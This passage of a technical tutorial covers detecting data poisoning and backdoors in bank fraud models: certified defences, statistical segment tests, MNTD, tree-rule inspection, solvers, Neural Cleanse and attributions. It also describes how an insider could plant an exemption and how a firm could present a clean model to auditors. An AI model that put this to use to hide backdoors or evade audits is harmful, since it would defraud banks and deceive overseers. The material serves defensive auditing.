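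Antidote never wrongly certifies a prediction, but it fails to certify some that are safe. It covers records an attacker has added, but not true frauds the attacker has relabelled or deleted. It works on single decision trees, not gradient-boosted ones.

Exact answers are hard to calculate even for simpler models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a loan applicant who poisons the data to get his own application approved. It proves that finding the smallest number of changes he needs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It calculates upper and lower limits instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also provides proofs that are correct but may fail to cover some cases that are safe. If a bank retrains its model often, an attacker can watch each new version and adapt his next records. *Keeping up with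 dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Voting ensembles

A bank can also train its model in a way that makes certificates easy to calculate. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate groups, assigning each record by a fixed calculation on its own contents. They train one model on each group and combine the models' predictions by vote. Adding or deleting a record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

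Suppose 11 models judge a payment, and nine vote "fraud" and two vote "legitimate". Three bad records could change at most three votes, which would leave a majority of six to five for "fraud". A fourth could reverse the result. In general, with two labels and an odd number of models, the decision is safe against

(winning votes − losing votes − 1) ÷ 2

added or deleted records, here (9 − 2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3. A relabelled record counts as one deletion and one addition, because the new label may move it to another group. The three changes in the example therefore cover only one relabelled record. If the bank ignores labels when it assigns records to groups, they cover three.

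*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method by using each record to train several models.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On small photographs, which are harder to classify, the guarantee covered nine.

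The drawback is greater still when fraud is rare. To protect a decision against 200 relabelled records, the bank in the running example would need at least 401 models and a unanimous vote, even if it ignored labels when forming the groups. Each model would learn from about 250 frauds instead of 100,000. Even if all 200 frauds that fit the exempted pattern were correctly labelled, about 60% of the models would see none of them. Those models might well approve such payments, and the vote could then approve a fraud by a wide margin. The certificate would still be valid even though the decision was wrong, because it guarantees only that a limited number of bad records could not have changed the decision.

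## Testing the model from the outside

An auditor who cannot get the training data, or has reason to distrust it, can still submit payments to the model and examine the scores. If the model was trained not to flag frauds in one small group of payments, its overall results barely change, so the auditor has to find that group. This usually takes payments from the group that are already labelled as fraud, which may be hard to obtain.

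### Why overall recall hides the exemption

Suppose the auditor in the running example collects 10,000 frauds with reliable labels. About 20 fall in the exempted region, and an untampered model would catch 16 of them. Missing those 16 lowers recall only from 80% to 79.84%, the same drop as in the earlier calculation for a full year.

Measured recall also varies by chance, depending on which frauds are in the test set. Its standard error is

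√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

The standard error is two and a half times the drop in recall. To reduce it to half the drop, the auditor would need 250,000 frauds, or two and a half years' worth at this bank. The auditor would also need to know precisely what the recall would have been without tampering. Accuracy over all payments would change even less than recall.

### How many tests it takes to reach the region

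No test can reveal the exemption unless at least one test payment falls in the exempted region. The rule for finding false labels in a random sample applies here too. If a share *p* of the payments that the auditor draws from lies in the region, the number of random tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The number of tests therefore depends on what the auditor draws from.

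| Auditor draws from | Looking for | Share | Tests for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | Any exempted payment | 0.002% | 150,000 |
| All payments | An exempted fraud | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |
| Known frauds | An exempted fraud | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Frauds that the model missed | An exempted fraud | 1% | 300 |

Test frauds can fall in the exempted region without revealing the exemption, because the model catches only 80% of frauds elsewhere. Of 1,500 test frauds, it misses about 302. On average, three of those are in the exempted region, and the auditor can't distinguish them from the other 299 without looking for a common pattern.

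### Recall by segment

An auditor can look for a pattern by dividing the test frauds into segments, for example by merchant category, amount and time of day, and calculating recall in each. If all 20 exempted frauds in the test set of 10,000 fall in one segment, an untampered model should catch about 16 of them. Its probability of missing all 20 by chance is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

An auditor who searches many segments will find some odd results by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the probability by the number of segments. After a search of a million segments, the chance of a false alarm as extreme as this one is still at most 1 in 100 million. In fact, far fewer frauds would be enough:

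| Segments searched | Frauds in one segment, all missed, that keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 |

The choice of segments matters more than their number. If the exempted pattern is a payment of 40 to 45 euros to a garden centre before six in the morning, the auditor might combine 400 merchant categories, 50 bands of amounts and four parts of the day into 80,000 segments, one of which could match the pattern exactly. Using only the 400 merchant categories would mix the exempted frauds with others. If the test set had 100 garden-centre frauds, the model would catch 64 of them instead of 80. A search of 400 categories would turn up a result that low by chance about 6% of the time, so it would be weak evidence. But if the segments are very fine, most of them contain no test frauds.

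The calculation also assumes that each fraud is a separate test. Twenty payments by one gang in one night may be nearly identical. The model is then likely to pass them all or flag them all, so they count for little more than one test.

Ruling out chance does not prove tampering either. A model that nobody tampered with may have been trained on few frauds of some kind and catch only 20% of them. It would then miss 20 out of 20 about 1% of the time, and there may be many such segments among 80,000. The auditor therefore needs to know how another model handles the same segment.

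The hardest part is getting labelled frauds in the segment being tested. If an insider relabelled frauds at garden centres as legitimate, the bank's own records will show none there. The auditor then needs outside labels, such as the card network's chargebacks or another bank's confirmed cases, though neither will include frauds that nobody reported.

### Planted test frauds

An auditor can also make up frauds and submit them to the model. This avoids the shortage of labels, since the auditor knows which payments are fraudulent. The auditor can start with real frauds that the model flags, overwrite some of their fields with many different combinations of values, and look for a combination that the model always passes.

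Each test payment covers many combinations at once, so the auditor needs far fewer payments than there are combinations. If there are ten fields, each divided into ten bands, there are 120 ways to choose three fields and 1,000 combinations of bands for each choice, or 120,000 combinations in total. Each payment has a value in every field, so it covers 120 combinations, and 1,000 well-chosen payments could in principle cover them all. With random values, the auditor would need about 14,700 payments for a 95% chance of covering them all.

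One passed fraud is weak evidence of tampering if an untampered model would also pass a fifth of such payments. The auditor should try each of the 120,000 combinations on at least ten different frauds to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. That takes at least 10,000 tests, which a computer can run quickly if the auditor can enter finished feature values.

A pattern that uses four fields raises the minimum tenfold. The bands may also be too coarse. If the exemption applies to one merchant out of 50,000, a test that covers only merchant categories will probably miss it. An attacker who knows which fields the auditor tests can choose a pattern that uses others. A later section covers proofs that outside testing can't find certain backdoors, however many tests the auditor runs.

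Tests through the live payment system are much slower, because the auditor first has to build up a history for each test account. The bank also has to keep the test payments out of its next training set or label them correctly. Otherwise it would record the undisputed ones as legitimate, and the audit would poison the model.

### Changing one field at a time

In a field-swap test, the auditor changes one field of a payment and keeps the rest the same. Some fields should hardly affect the score when the others don't change. If a flagged transfer scores 88% for almost every payee but 12% for one, the auditor should investigate why.

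Changing one field at a time works well when the exemption depends on a single payee, merchant or branch. If it depends on three fields, changing one has an effect only when the other two already match the exemption, which will rarely be true of a flagged fraud the auditor picks at random.

An auditor can search more efficiently by starting from frauds that the model missed. An exempted fraud has a low score because it meets every condition of the pattern, so changing any one of the fields that the pattern uses should restore its normal score. For example, the score of a garden-centre fraud at five in the morning might jump from 12% to 88% when the auditor changes the time to seven. If the model missed a fraud because it looks like the customer's usual spending, the same kind of change will normally affect the score less.

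In the running example, the auditor could submit 1,500 known frauds, keep the 302 or so that the model missed, and try ten other values in each of 30 fields, which would take about 90,000 queries. On average, three of the missed frauds are exempted, and an untampered model would have caught 2.4 of those. The chance that at least one shows the jump is about 91%. Starting with 1,875 frauds would raise it to 95%.

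Some jumps in the score have harmless causes. The score of a boosted-tree model moves in steps, so a change from 199 to 201 euros can matter if many trees split at 200 euros. A merchant with many past frauds should also get a higher score than one with none. To allow for this, the auditor can swap merchants with similar fraud histories or hold the history features fixed. Swaps can also produce impossible payments, such as a hotel booking with a supermarket's category code. The training data contains no such payments, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless.

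### Comparison with an independent model

To find unusual decisions by the model, the auditor can compare it with a second model that other people trained on data the suspected insider could not touch. The auditor gives both models the same payments and lists those that only the second one flags.

Suppose the comparison model also has a recall of 80% but catches 3,000 of the frauds a year that the bank's model misses for ordinary reasons. It should also catch about 160 of the exempted frauds. About 5% of the resulting list of roughly 3,160 frauds would then come from the exempted region, compared with 1% of all the frauds the bank's model misses. This higher share makes the cluster easier to see when the auditor divides the list into segments.

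The auditor doesn't need labels to list the disagreements, so they can run the comparison on a whole year of payments and send only suspicious groups to investigators.

The weakness of comparing the bank's model with a second model is the second model's training data. If both models learned from the same false labels, both may have the same exemption, and the comparison won't reveal it. Training the second model on another bank's data avoids this, but that data reflects different customers. A version of the model from before the suspect joined the bank is easy to use, although it will also disagree with the current model about new kinds of fraud. Even models without an exemption disagree when they differ only in their random seeds, so the auditor can train ten comparison models and concentrate on groups of payments that all ten flag and the bank's model passes.

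*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions an earlier method called Distill-and-Compare, which trains one model on a public dataset and another to imitate the audited model, then compares the two. An imitation is easier to analyse but can miss the exempted region. If it were trained on the audited model's scores for a million random payments, only about 20 of those payments would lie in that region, and the imitation might treat them as noise.

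### Releasing flagged payments at random

Because blocked payments never get a label, a bank may count them all as caught fraud. This exaggerates recall, and any comparison model trained on the bank's data inherits the error. One remedy is to let a small random share of flagged payments through and wait for complaints.

Suppose the bank flags 160,000 payments a year, half of them fraudulent, and releases 1%. About 800 of the 1,600 released payments are fraudulent. Since each released payment represents 100 flagged ones, the bank estimates that it flagged 80,000 frauds, with a standard error of about 2,000. If customers report every fraud, this estimate does not depend on the model's score or an investigator's label.

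At 240 euros each, the 800 frauds would cost 192,000 euros a year, four times as much as the 200 exempted frauds. The bank could reduce the cost by releasing only small payments, but it would learn nothing about large ones. It would also have to refund customers it had knowingly left exposed.

Random release mainly supplies unbiased labels for the other tests. It cannot reveal an exemption directly, because the model does not flag exempted payments. It would expose the opposite kind of tampering, such as a model that blocks one merchant's honest customers, if the bank flags enough of that merchant's payments. If a merchant had 200 flagged payments a year, the bank would release only about two of them.

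The release rule could allow an insider who controls the random draw to get accomplices' payments released. The auditor should therefore repeat the draw from its recorded seed, or check that the released share is about 1% for every merchant and branch.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Researchers have also trained detectors to recognise a tampered model from a few of its answers. A well-known early example is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The method has three steps:

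1. Train thousands of "shadow models" for the same task as the audited model. Half are clean, and half have backdoors with randomly chosen triggers, target answers and shares of poisoned records.
2. Give every shadow model the same ten queries and combine each model's answers into one list. Train a further network, the meta-classifier, to tell from this list whether a model has a backdoor.
3. Give the ten queries to the audited model and let the meta-classifier turn its answers into a suspicion score.

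The queries start as random values. The training program then adjusts them together with the meta-classifier's parameters θ, so as to minimise

Σ_i *L*(META(*f*_i(*x*₁), …, *f*_i(*x*₁₀); θ), *b*_i)

where *f*_i is a shadow model, *b*_i is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if not, and *L* measures the meta-classifier's error. The tuned queries need not look like real records. They are inputs for which the answers of clean and tampered models tend to differ.

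Xu and colleagues report results as AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. MNTD's average AUC was above 97% on images, speech, text and tabular data. On the image task the researchers timed, preparing 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking a model then took a few milliseconds.

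The tabular task was to tell households from businesses by their electricity use, recorded by smart meters in Ireland. MNTD's AUC was 98.10% when the trigger replaced a few hours of readings, and 99.98% when it was blended into the whole record.

An attacker who knew the meta-classifier and its queries could always evade this version by also training the tampered model to get a low suspicion score. Xu and colleagues made a robust version that gives the meta-classifier new random parameters and tunes only the queries, so the attacker cannot know what to train against. Its AUC against such an attacker averaged about 90%. On the smart-meter task, it was 97.27% for the replaced readings and 88.79% for the blended trigger.

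Later tests were much less favourable. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, pointed out that AUC compares many models with one another, while an auditor usually has one model and needs a threshold to judge it. When they set the threshold in advance from the shadow models used to train MNTD, it judged about 50% of new image models correctly, the same as guessing. The new models generally scored above the threshold whether or not they had a backdoor.

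The shift probably came from differences in how the models were trained. Qiu and colleagues measured an AUC of 13.3% with a larger network, where the clean models had trained for twice as long as the tampered ones. This means MNTD usually gave the clean models higher suspicion scores. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) found MNTD only slightly better than guessing and attributed this to its reliance on raw output scores, which change with the training settings. An auditor with only black-box access may not know those settings.

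*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tested MNTD on malware classifiers and found an AUC of 0.960 for an ordinary backdoor, but below 0.557 when the backdoor protected only one family of malware. A backdoor that exempts one group's frauds resembles the single-family case.

Other detectors can outperform MNTD. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organisers made image-model backdoors that were deliberately hard to detect. MNTD scored 63.4% on the main detection task and 49.8% in the final round, while the winning teams scored over 99% in both. However, in the main task the teams could train their detectors on networks the organisers had labelled as clean or tampered. An auditor examining one bank's model has no such set of labelled networks from the same attacker.

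MNTD also has a technical problem with fraud models built from boosted trees. To tune its queries, the training program must calculate how a small change in each query would affect the shadow models' answers. Boosted trees change their answers in steps, so most small changes have no effect. An auditor could use MNTD with untuned queries, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. The backdoors in their experiments also came from poisoning 5 to 50% of the training records. In the running example, the exemption covers 0.002% of payments, and ten queries chosen without knowledge of the pattern are unlikely to match it.

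### When the bank answers test queries differently

All these tests depend on the auditor seeing the same decisions as customers do. A bank that recognises test payments could send them to a clean model and keep the tampered one for real traffic, or an insider could arrange this without the bank's knowledge. The bank could also wait until after the audit to add an exemption.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied the second possibility for audits of fairness. The auditor measures the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. After the audit, the firm may replace its model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to all the auditor's queries. If the model can fit any set of labels, and the auditor has queried shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the two groups, the measured difference can still change by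 up to

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

An auditor who queried 10% of each group would still face a possible change of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The formula depends only on how many members of each group the auditor queries, so choosing queries cleverly works no better than randomly sampling the same share of each group.

The researchers then tried 500 settings of four kinds of models, including decision trees and boosted trees, on data about students, income and reoffending. The more easily a model could fit arbitrary labels, the more room the firm had for manipulation. That room was close to the maximum on the student and income data but much smaller on the reoffending data. Godinot and colleagues hope such results will persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

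For a fraud model, the equivalent would be an exemption added after the audit that covers none of the tested payments. Repeating the old queries would not detect it, so the auditor needs new ones each time. Segment tests can still be useful despite this result, because it applies to a firm that can choose any model consistent with its answers. A fraudster needs an exemption that covers payments he can make, and an auditor may have good reasons to test certain segments.

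Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study the other possibility, in which the firm recognises the auditor's queries and changes its answers to look fair. Their auditor checks the firm's answers against labelled data, records whose correct answers are known, and becomes suspicious if there are too many errors. They prove that this check fails if the firm knows what the auditor will accept, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor must therefore keep the labelled data private.

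Privacy helped, but firms could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups in experiments on employment records and photographs. The researchers raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 in four settings, including one that used boosted trees. The unfairness that a firm could hide fell to zero only in the setting that involved recognising smiles in photographs. That task is comparatively easy, so an honest model makes few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. On harder tasks, manipulated answers can pass as ordinary mistakes.

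Both papers are about fairness, and the auditor's check for errors does not carry over directly to fraud. A firm that disguises unfair decisions has to change some correct answers into wrong ones, and the auditor looks for those errors. But a bank that hides an exemption makes its answers more accurate, because the clean model catches frauds that the live one passes. The bank would then get excellent results when the auditor tests it on labelled frauds.

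A better check is to compare test answers with decisions the bank has already made. The auditor can use the ledger and customers' complaints to find frauds that the live system approved, then resubmit them with their original feature values. In the running example, the live model approves 20,160 frauds a year, of which a clean model would flag 160. Resubmitting about 380 frauds would give a 95% chance of including at least one of those 160. A fixed model always gives the same score to the same values, so if the version, rules and threshold have not changed, a single answer that differs from the original decision shows that something other than the live model is responding.

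A bank that expects this check can look up each query in its records and repeat the old decision. The auditor can make that harder by changing the amounts by a few cents, but the evidence is then less certain because even a small change can occasionally alter a score. Payments through ordinary customer accounts are even harder to recognise as tests if only the auditor knows the timing and accounts. An auditor with access to the bank's systems can also confirm directly which model is deployed, as a later section explains.

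## Examining the inside of the model

An auditor who has the model file can look for an exemption in the model's rules, without having to submit a payment that happens to fit it. How well this works depends on the type of model. Gradient-boosted trees consist of conditions that a person can read and a program can check exhaustively. A neural network has no such conditions, so the auditor has to search for a trigger indirectly, mostly with methods that researchers developed for images.

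### Reading the rules of boosted trees

The conditions on the path to a leaf form what Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call the leaf's box. Two leaves from different trees overlap if one payment can meet both sets of conditions. This suggests a search in four steps:

1. List the leaves that lower the fraud score most.
2. Join overlapping leaves from different trees into regions, and add up their values.
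3. Count the training records in each region.
4. Rank the regions, with large reductions that rest on few records at the top.

The number of records behind a score reduction matters because legitimate reductions are usually based on many. For example, a model may well lower the score for a device the customer has used before, and millions of payments will support that rule. A large reduction based on only a few thousand payments needs an explanation.

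Suppose a model has only three trees, a starting value of zero and 100 million training records. It passes a payment if the total is below zero, which corresponds to a fraud probability below 50%. The values in the table already include the learning rate.

| Tree | Leaf | Conditions | Value | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Garden centre, before 6:00 | −2.0 | 40,000 |
| 1 | A2 | Garden centre, 6:00 or later | −0.1 | 1.96 million |
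| 1 | A3 | Any other merchant | +0.1 | 98 million |
| 2 | B1 | 40–45 euros, before 6:00 | −1.8 | 200,000 |
| 2 | B2 | 40–45 euros, 6:00 or later | 0 | 4.8 million |
| 2 | B3 | Any other amount | +0.1 | 95 million |
| 3 | C1 | Familiar device | −1.5 | 90 million |
| 3 | C2 | New device | +2.0 | 10 million |

The three most negative leaves are A1, B1 and C1. C1 covers 90% of all payments and makes sense. A1 and B1 cover far fewer payments, and they overlap. Together they subtract 3.8 from the total for garden-centre payments of 40 to 45 euros before 6 a.m., a region with only 2,000 training records.

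An ordinary payment from a new device has a total of 2.2, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 90%. If it reaches only leaf A1, the total is 0.1, and if it reaches only leaf B1, the total is 0.3. The model still flags it in both cases. If it reaches both leaves, the total is −1.8, the probability is 14%, and the payment gets through. An auditor who read the trees one at a time would find two slightly odd leaves but miss the exemption they create together.

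There are 18 ways to choose one leaf from each of these trees, and four of them are contradictory because a payment cannot take place both before and after six. Real models have far more combinations. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) puts the number at 2^(*d*·*B*) for *B* trees that are each *d* questions deep. For 300 trees that are each six questions deep, that is about 10⁵⁴², too many for any program to list even after discarding the contradictory ones. The auditor can instead build up regions from the most negative leaves, or start from past payments that have several risk signs but low scores and see which rare leaves they share.

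A tool called EKiML automates part of this work for single decision trees and random forests. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), it can extract hidden rules from a suspect model and can also plant them, either by adding training examples or by changing the saved trees.

Someone who edits the model file directly may leave another trace. Training sets each leaf's value from the records that reach it, using the formula in the section on hidden exemptions. An auditor with the training data can recalculate the values and look for leaves that don't match. Many programs build each tree from a random sample of records, so the auditor also needs the random seed and training settings.

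### Exact answers from a constraint solver

A ranking can miss an exemption that is spread over many weak leaves. A constraint solver is a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, or proves that none exist, regardless of where the search starts. The auditor might use one to check whether any payment above 1,000 euros from a new device to a new payee can score below the threshold.

The solver needs the model as a formula. A conversion program turns each tree into nested if-then-else statements, adds up their outputs and joins the sum to the auditor's conditions. In the three-tree example, the auditor could ask whether any payment from a new device can pass. The new device adds 2.0, so a payment passes only if the other two trees together contribute less than −2.0. Only A1 and B1 do, and the solver would return a payment that reaches both, such as 42 euros to a garden centre at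 five in the morning. If the auditor asked only about payments at six or later, the lowest possible total would be 1.9, so the solver would prove that none can pass, which test payments alone could not do.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied this method to models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. He wrote four rules that any reasonable model should satisfy. A boosted model with 100 trees classified 82.5% of test sites correctly, but the solver found a violation of every rule, each within a second.

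One rule covered sites with weak shaking, far from any riverbank or similar drop in the ground. The training data had just four such sites, none of which had slid, yet the model gave one hypothetical site a 54% probability of sliding. Nobody had tampered with the model. It had seen too few of these sites and applied patterns learned from other kinds. A violation can therefore help an auditor decide where to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

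The solver may also return a payment that cannot exist, such as the fifth payment of the day on an account with no payments that week. The auditor then has to add a condition that excludes it and run the solver again. Kumar also warns that the formula must include the model's starting value and round numbers exactly as the model does. He checked every violation on the real model.

These examples had only four features. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding even one input on a chosen side of the threshold is also NP-complete for tree ensembles, so the search can take too long on large models. Questions about one customer are much easier to answer because most values are fixed. In *CERBO* (2026), which studies what people could change to reverse a boosted model's decision about them, an exact calculation took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person.

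For broader questions, a program called Veritas, by Devos and colleagues, computes an upper and a lower limit on the answer, which move closer together the longer it runs. Suppose the auditor wants to find the lowest total that any payment with certain risk signs can reach, and payments with totals below zero pass. If the lower limit is above zero, no payment with those signs can pass. If Veritas finds one with a total below zero, at least one can pass. If the limits are −0.8 and 0.3 when time runs out, the auditor still doesn't know whether any can pass.

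The researchers tested Veritas on models with 25 to 500 trees, each three to eight questions deep, and allowed it 30 seconds per query. On three of four datasets, including one of insurance claims, the lower limit was at least half the upper limit in more than 95% of cases. The limits were further apart for larger and deeper models.

Veritas can also search for the inputs on which two models' outputs differ most. An auditor who has trained a comparison model could use this to search all possible payments for disagreements, including kinds that nobody has made yet. The largest disagreements may well lie where neither model had much data, so the auditor should restrict the search to realistic payments.

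### Monotonicity constraints

A bank can rule out some exemptions in advance. Programs such as XGBoost support monotonicity constraints, which prevent the score from falling when a chosen feature rises. If the bank applied one to the amount, a model that passed a 42-euro payment would also have to pass the same payment at any lower amount. The exemption in the example would then have to cover everything below 45 euros instead of just 40 to 45, which would make it easier to find.

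An auditor can check such a constraint quickly by testing each tree separately. If no tree's output falls when the amount rises, the sum cannot fall either. Kumar checked 100 trees one by one in a total of 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole model at once. If a tree fails the check, the model may still satisfy the constraint, because other trees may offset the drop.

Constraints apply to one feature at a time and only work on features whose values have a natural order, which merchant categories do not have. They can also reduce accuracy. In the earthquake study, constraints on three features enforced the rule about stronger shaking, but the model still broke the other three rules, and its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. Fraud models could also lose considerable accuracy, since thieves often try out a stolen card with a very small payment.

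### Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and fine-pruning

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by trying to construct one. For each label the network can give, it looks for a pattern *u* and a mask *m* that change a record *x* to

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *u*

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each field, which sets how much of that field the pattern replaces. The search looks for the smallest mask that still gives most records the chosen label. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) explains that the method assumes attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. A label that needs a much smaller mask than the others is therefore suspect.

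"Much smaller" has a precise meaning here. Neural Cleanse takes the median mask size, measures how far each label's mask is from it, and calls the median of those distances the MAD. The anomaly score is

distance from the median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

and a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. This cannot work for a model with two labels. If the masks have sizes 3 and 9, the median is 6 and both distances are 3, so the MAD is also 3. The score is then 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.6745, and it is the same for any two different sizes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, make the general point that two labels provide too few values to establish what is normal. A fraud classifier normally has exactly two.

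Beatrix examines how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. For each record, it calculates a table of the products of these outputs, called a Gram matrix, and measures how far the table differs from those of clean records with the same label. A trigger may produce unusual combinations of outputs even when each output looks normal. To detect these combinations, the auditor needs some records that carry the trigger.

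Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding it first. It deletes neurons that are barely active on clean records, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Xiang and colleagues note that pruning can reduce accuracy, may delete neurons from a network that has no backdoor, and doesn't show whether a backdoor existed. An auditor could still learn something by listing the payments that the network passed before pruning but flags afterwards.

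Payment data causes problems for all searches of this kind. Pixels share one scale, but a change of 20 euros has no obvious equivalent in a change of merchant. A search that adjusts values gradually may also produce a payment that is 60% garden centre and 40% petrol station. The auditor can force it to choose real categories, but this makes the search harder.

Tajalli and colleagues tested the three methods on neural networks with their CatBack backdoor. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix detected none of the attacks, but most of these results are weak evidence that CatBack is hard to detect. When data has two labels, the Neural Cleanse formula always gives about the same score, and 11 of the 12 tests on such data scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Beatrix also standardises its result with a median, and it gave the equivalent of 0.6745 in 11 of 12 tests.

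The forest data was a fairer test because it has seven labels. On this data, the three tampered networks had Neural Cleanse scores of 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52, while one clean network scored 1.91. Beatrix's scores also stayed far below its threshold. So the methods failed where they had a chance to succeed, though this was only one dataset.

The researchers report that fine-pruning failed in over 75% of cases. In their detailed results, the trigger still worked more than 60% of the time in nine of twelve tests, even after they pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the affected layers. On the card-fraud data, the trigger's success rate fell to 0.15% in a network called FTT but remained at 91.49% in another called SAINT. In these tests too, the trigger made the model flag payments rather than pass them.

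### Alternatives for two labels and detectors with guarantees

Xiang and colleagues propose a test that does not compare labels with each other. For a fraud model, it would work like this:

1. Take a set of known frauds that the model flags.
2. For each one, find the smallest change that makes the model pass it.
3. Apply that change to the other frauds and record the share that now pass.
4. Average the shares. A result above one half suggests a backdoor.

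In a clean network, the smallest change that alters the model's output for one record usually does not work on others. A backdoor provides one change that works on nearly all of them. The evidence comes from tests on six image datasets, and the supporting theory assumes values that vary continuously.

Fraud models may break the rule without any tampering. In the three-tree example, changing "new device" to "familiar device" takes 3.5 off the total, enough to get every flagged payment through, so the average would be 100% even without the planted garden-centre exemption. The exemption requires changes to three fields, so the search for the smallest change would probably miss it. An auditor could hold the device fixed and search again, but would have to repeat this for every strong, legitimate risk sign.

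Certified detectors come with a guarantee that they will find every backdoor of a certain kind. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe what they call the first such detector. CBD adds random noise to one record per label many times and measures how often the model outputs each label. It averages these rates over the records and takes the highest. In a network with a backdoor, one label tends to dominate. CBD compares the highest average with those of a few clean networks trained for the purpose, and raises an alarm if it is unusually high.

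The guarantee covers triggers that change a record only slightly and still work when noise is added. For small random triggers on four image datasets, it covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks. CBD detected somewhat more attacks than the guarantee covered, and raised false alarms on 0 to 10% of clean networks. CBD assumes a single trigger and a single target label. The garden-centre exemption would probably fall outside the guarantee, because changing the amount by a few euros or the time by an hour switches it off. There is also no standard way to add a little noise to a merchant category.

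As of 2026, there still seem to be no backdoor detectors designed for tabular models. *TimeGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that forecast time series and proposes a training method that keeps a model from learning the backdoor. This method is more useful to a bank than to an outside auditor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), a study of detection for consumer protection, warns that an attacker might defeat comparisons between labels by planting a backdoor for each label.

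An exact search is even harder than for the tree questions above. The auditor would have to determine whether some pattern exists such that every record containing it passes. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for a common type of network, this question belongs to a class of problems that experts believe to be harder than NP-complete problems.

### Feature attributions

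Feature attributions divide a model's output among the fields of a record. The best-known method, SHAP, writes the total for a payment as

*F*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_n

where φ₀ is the output for typical payments and each other φ is the contribution of one field. To calculate the contributions, SHAP replaces the fields of a typical payment with those of *x* one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that each field makes.

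In the three-tree example, a typical payment could be one made from a new device during the day, to another kind of shop and for a different amount. Its total is 2.2, while the total for the exempted payment from a new device is −1.8. SHAP divides the difference of −4.0 into −1.85 for the hour, −1.15 for the merchant and −1.00 for the amount. The auditor can see which fields lowered the score, but not that they lower it only in combination.

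Banks often summarise attributions by averaging their size over all payments, which hides a rare exemption. The 2,000 exempted payments add less than 0.00004 to the average for the hour. Attributions are more useful when the auditor examines individual frauds that the model missed. If the same three fields greatly lowered the fraud score in 20 of these cases, the auditor has a pattern to test.

Attributions can be falsely reassuring even for a single record. One rule in Kumar's study was that a model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than five metres. For a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model gave a 91% probability of sliding. SHAP attributed this to the site's location, strong shaking and a steep slope, and ranked groundwater last. An engineer would have found the explanation plausible and missed the broken rule. Kumar also cites a proof that SHAP can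 give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Someone who controls the model can manipulate it so that its attributions look harmless.

For boosted trees, a solver can give a more exact explanation than SHAP. It starts with all the values of a payment and tests each field in turn, removing it if the remaining values still guarantee the same decision. For the exempted payment, it could remove the device, because garden-centre payments of 40 to 45 euros before six pass from any device. It could not remove the merchant, amount or hour, so the auditor would see the planted pattern, which they could only guess at from SHAP's three numbers.

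### Planted and natural patterns

Finding the pattern does not reveal where it came from. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They added computer-generated hats to photographs of cats and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures then tended to classify images containing a hat as cats. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. The researchers also found a trigger that nobody had planted, since adding a tennis ball to other pictures made an ordinary network classify them as "tennis ball".

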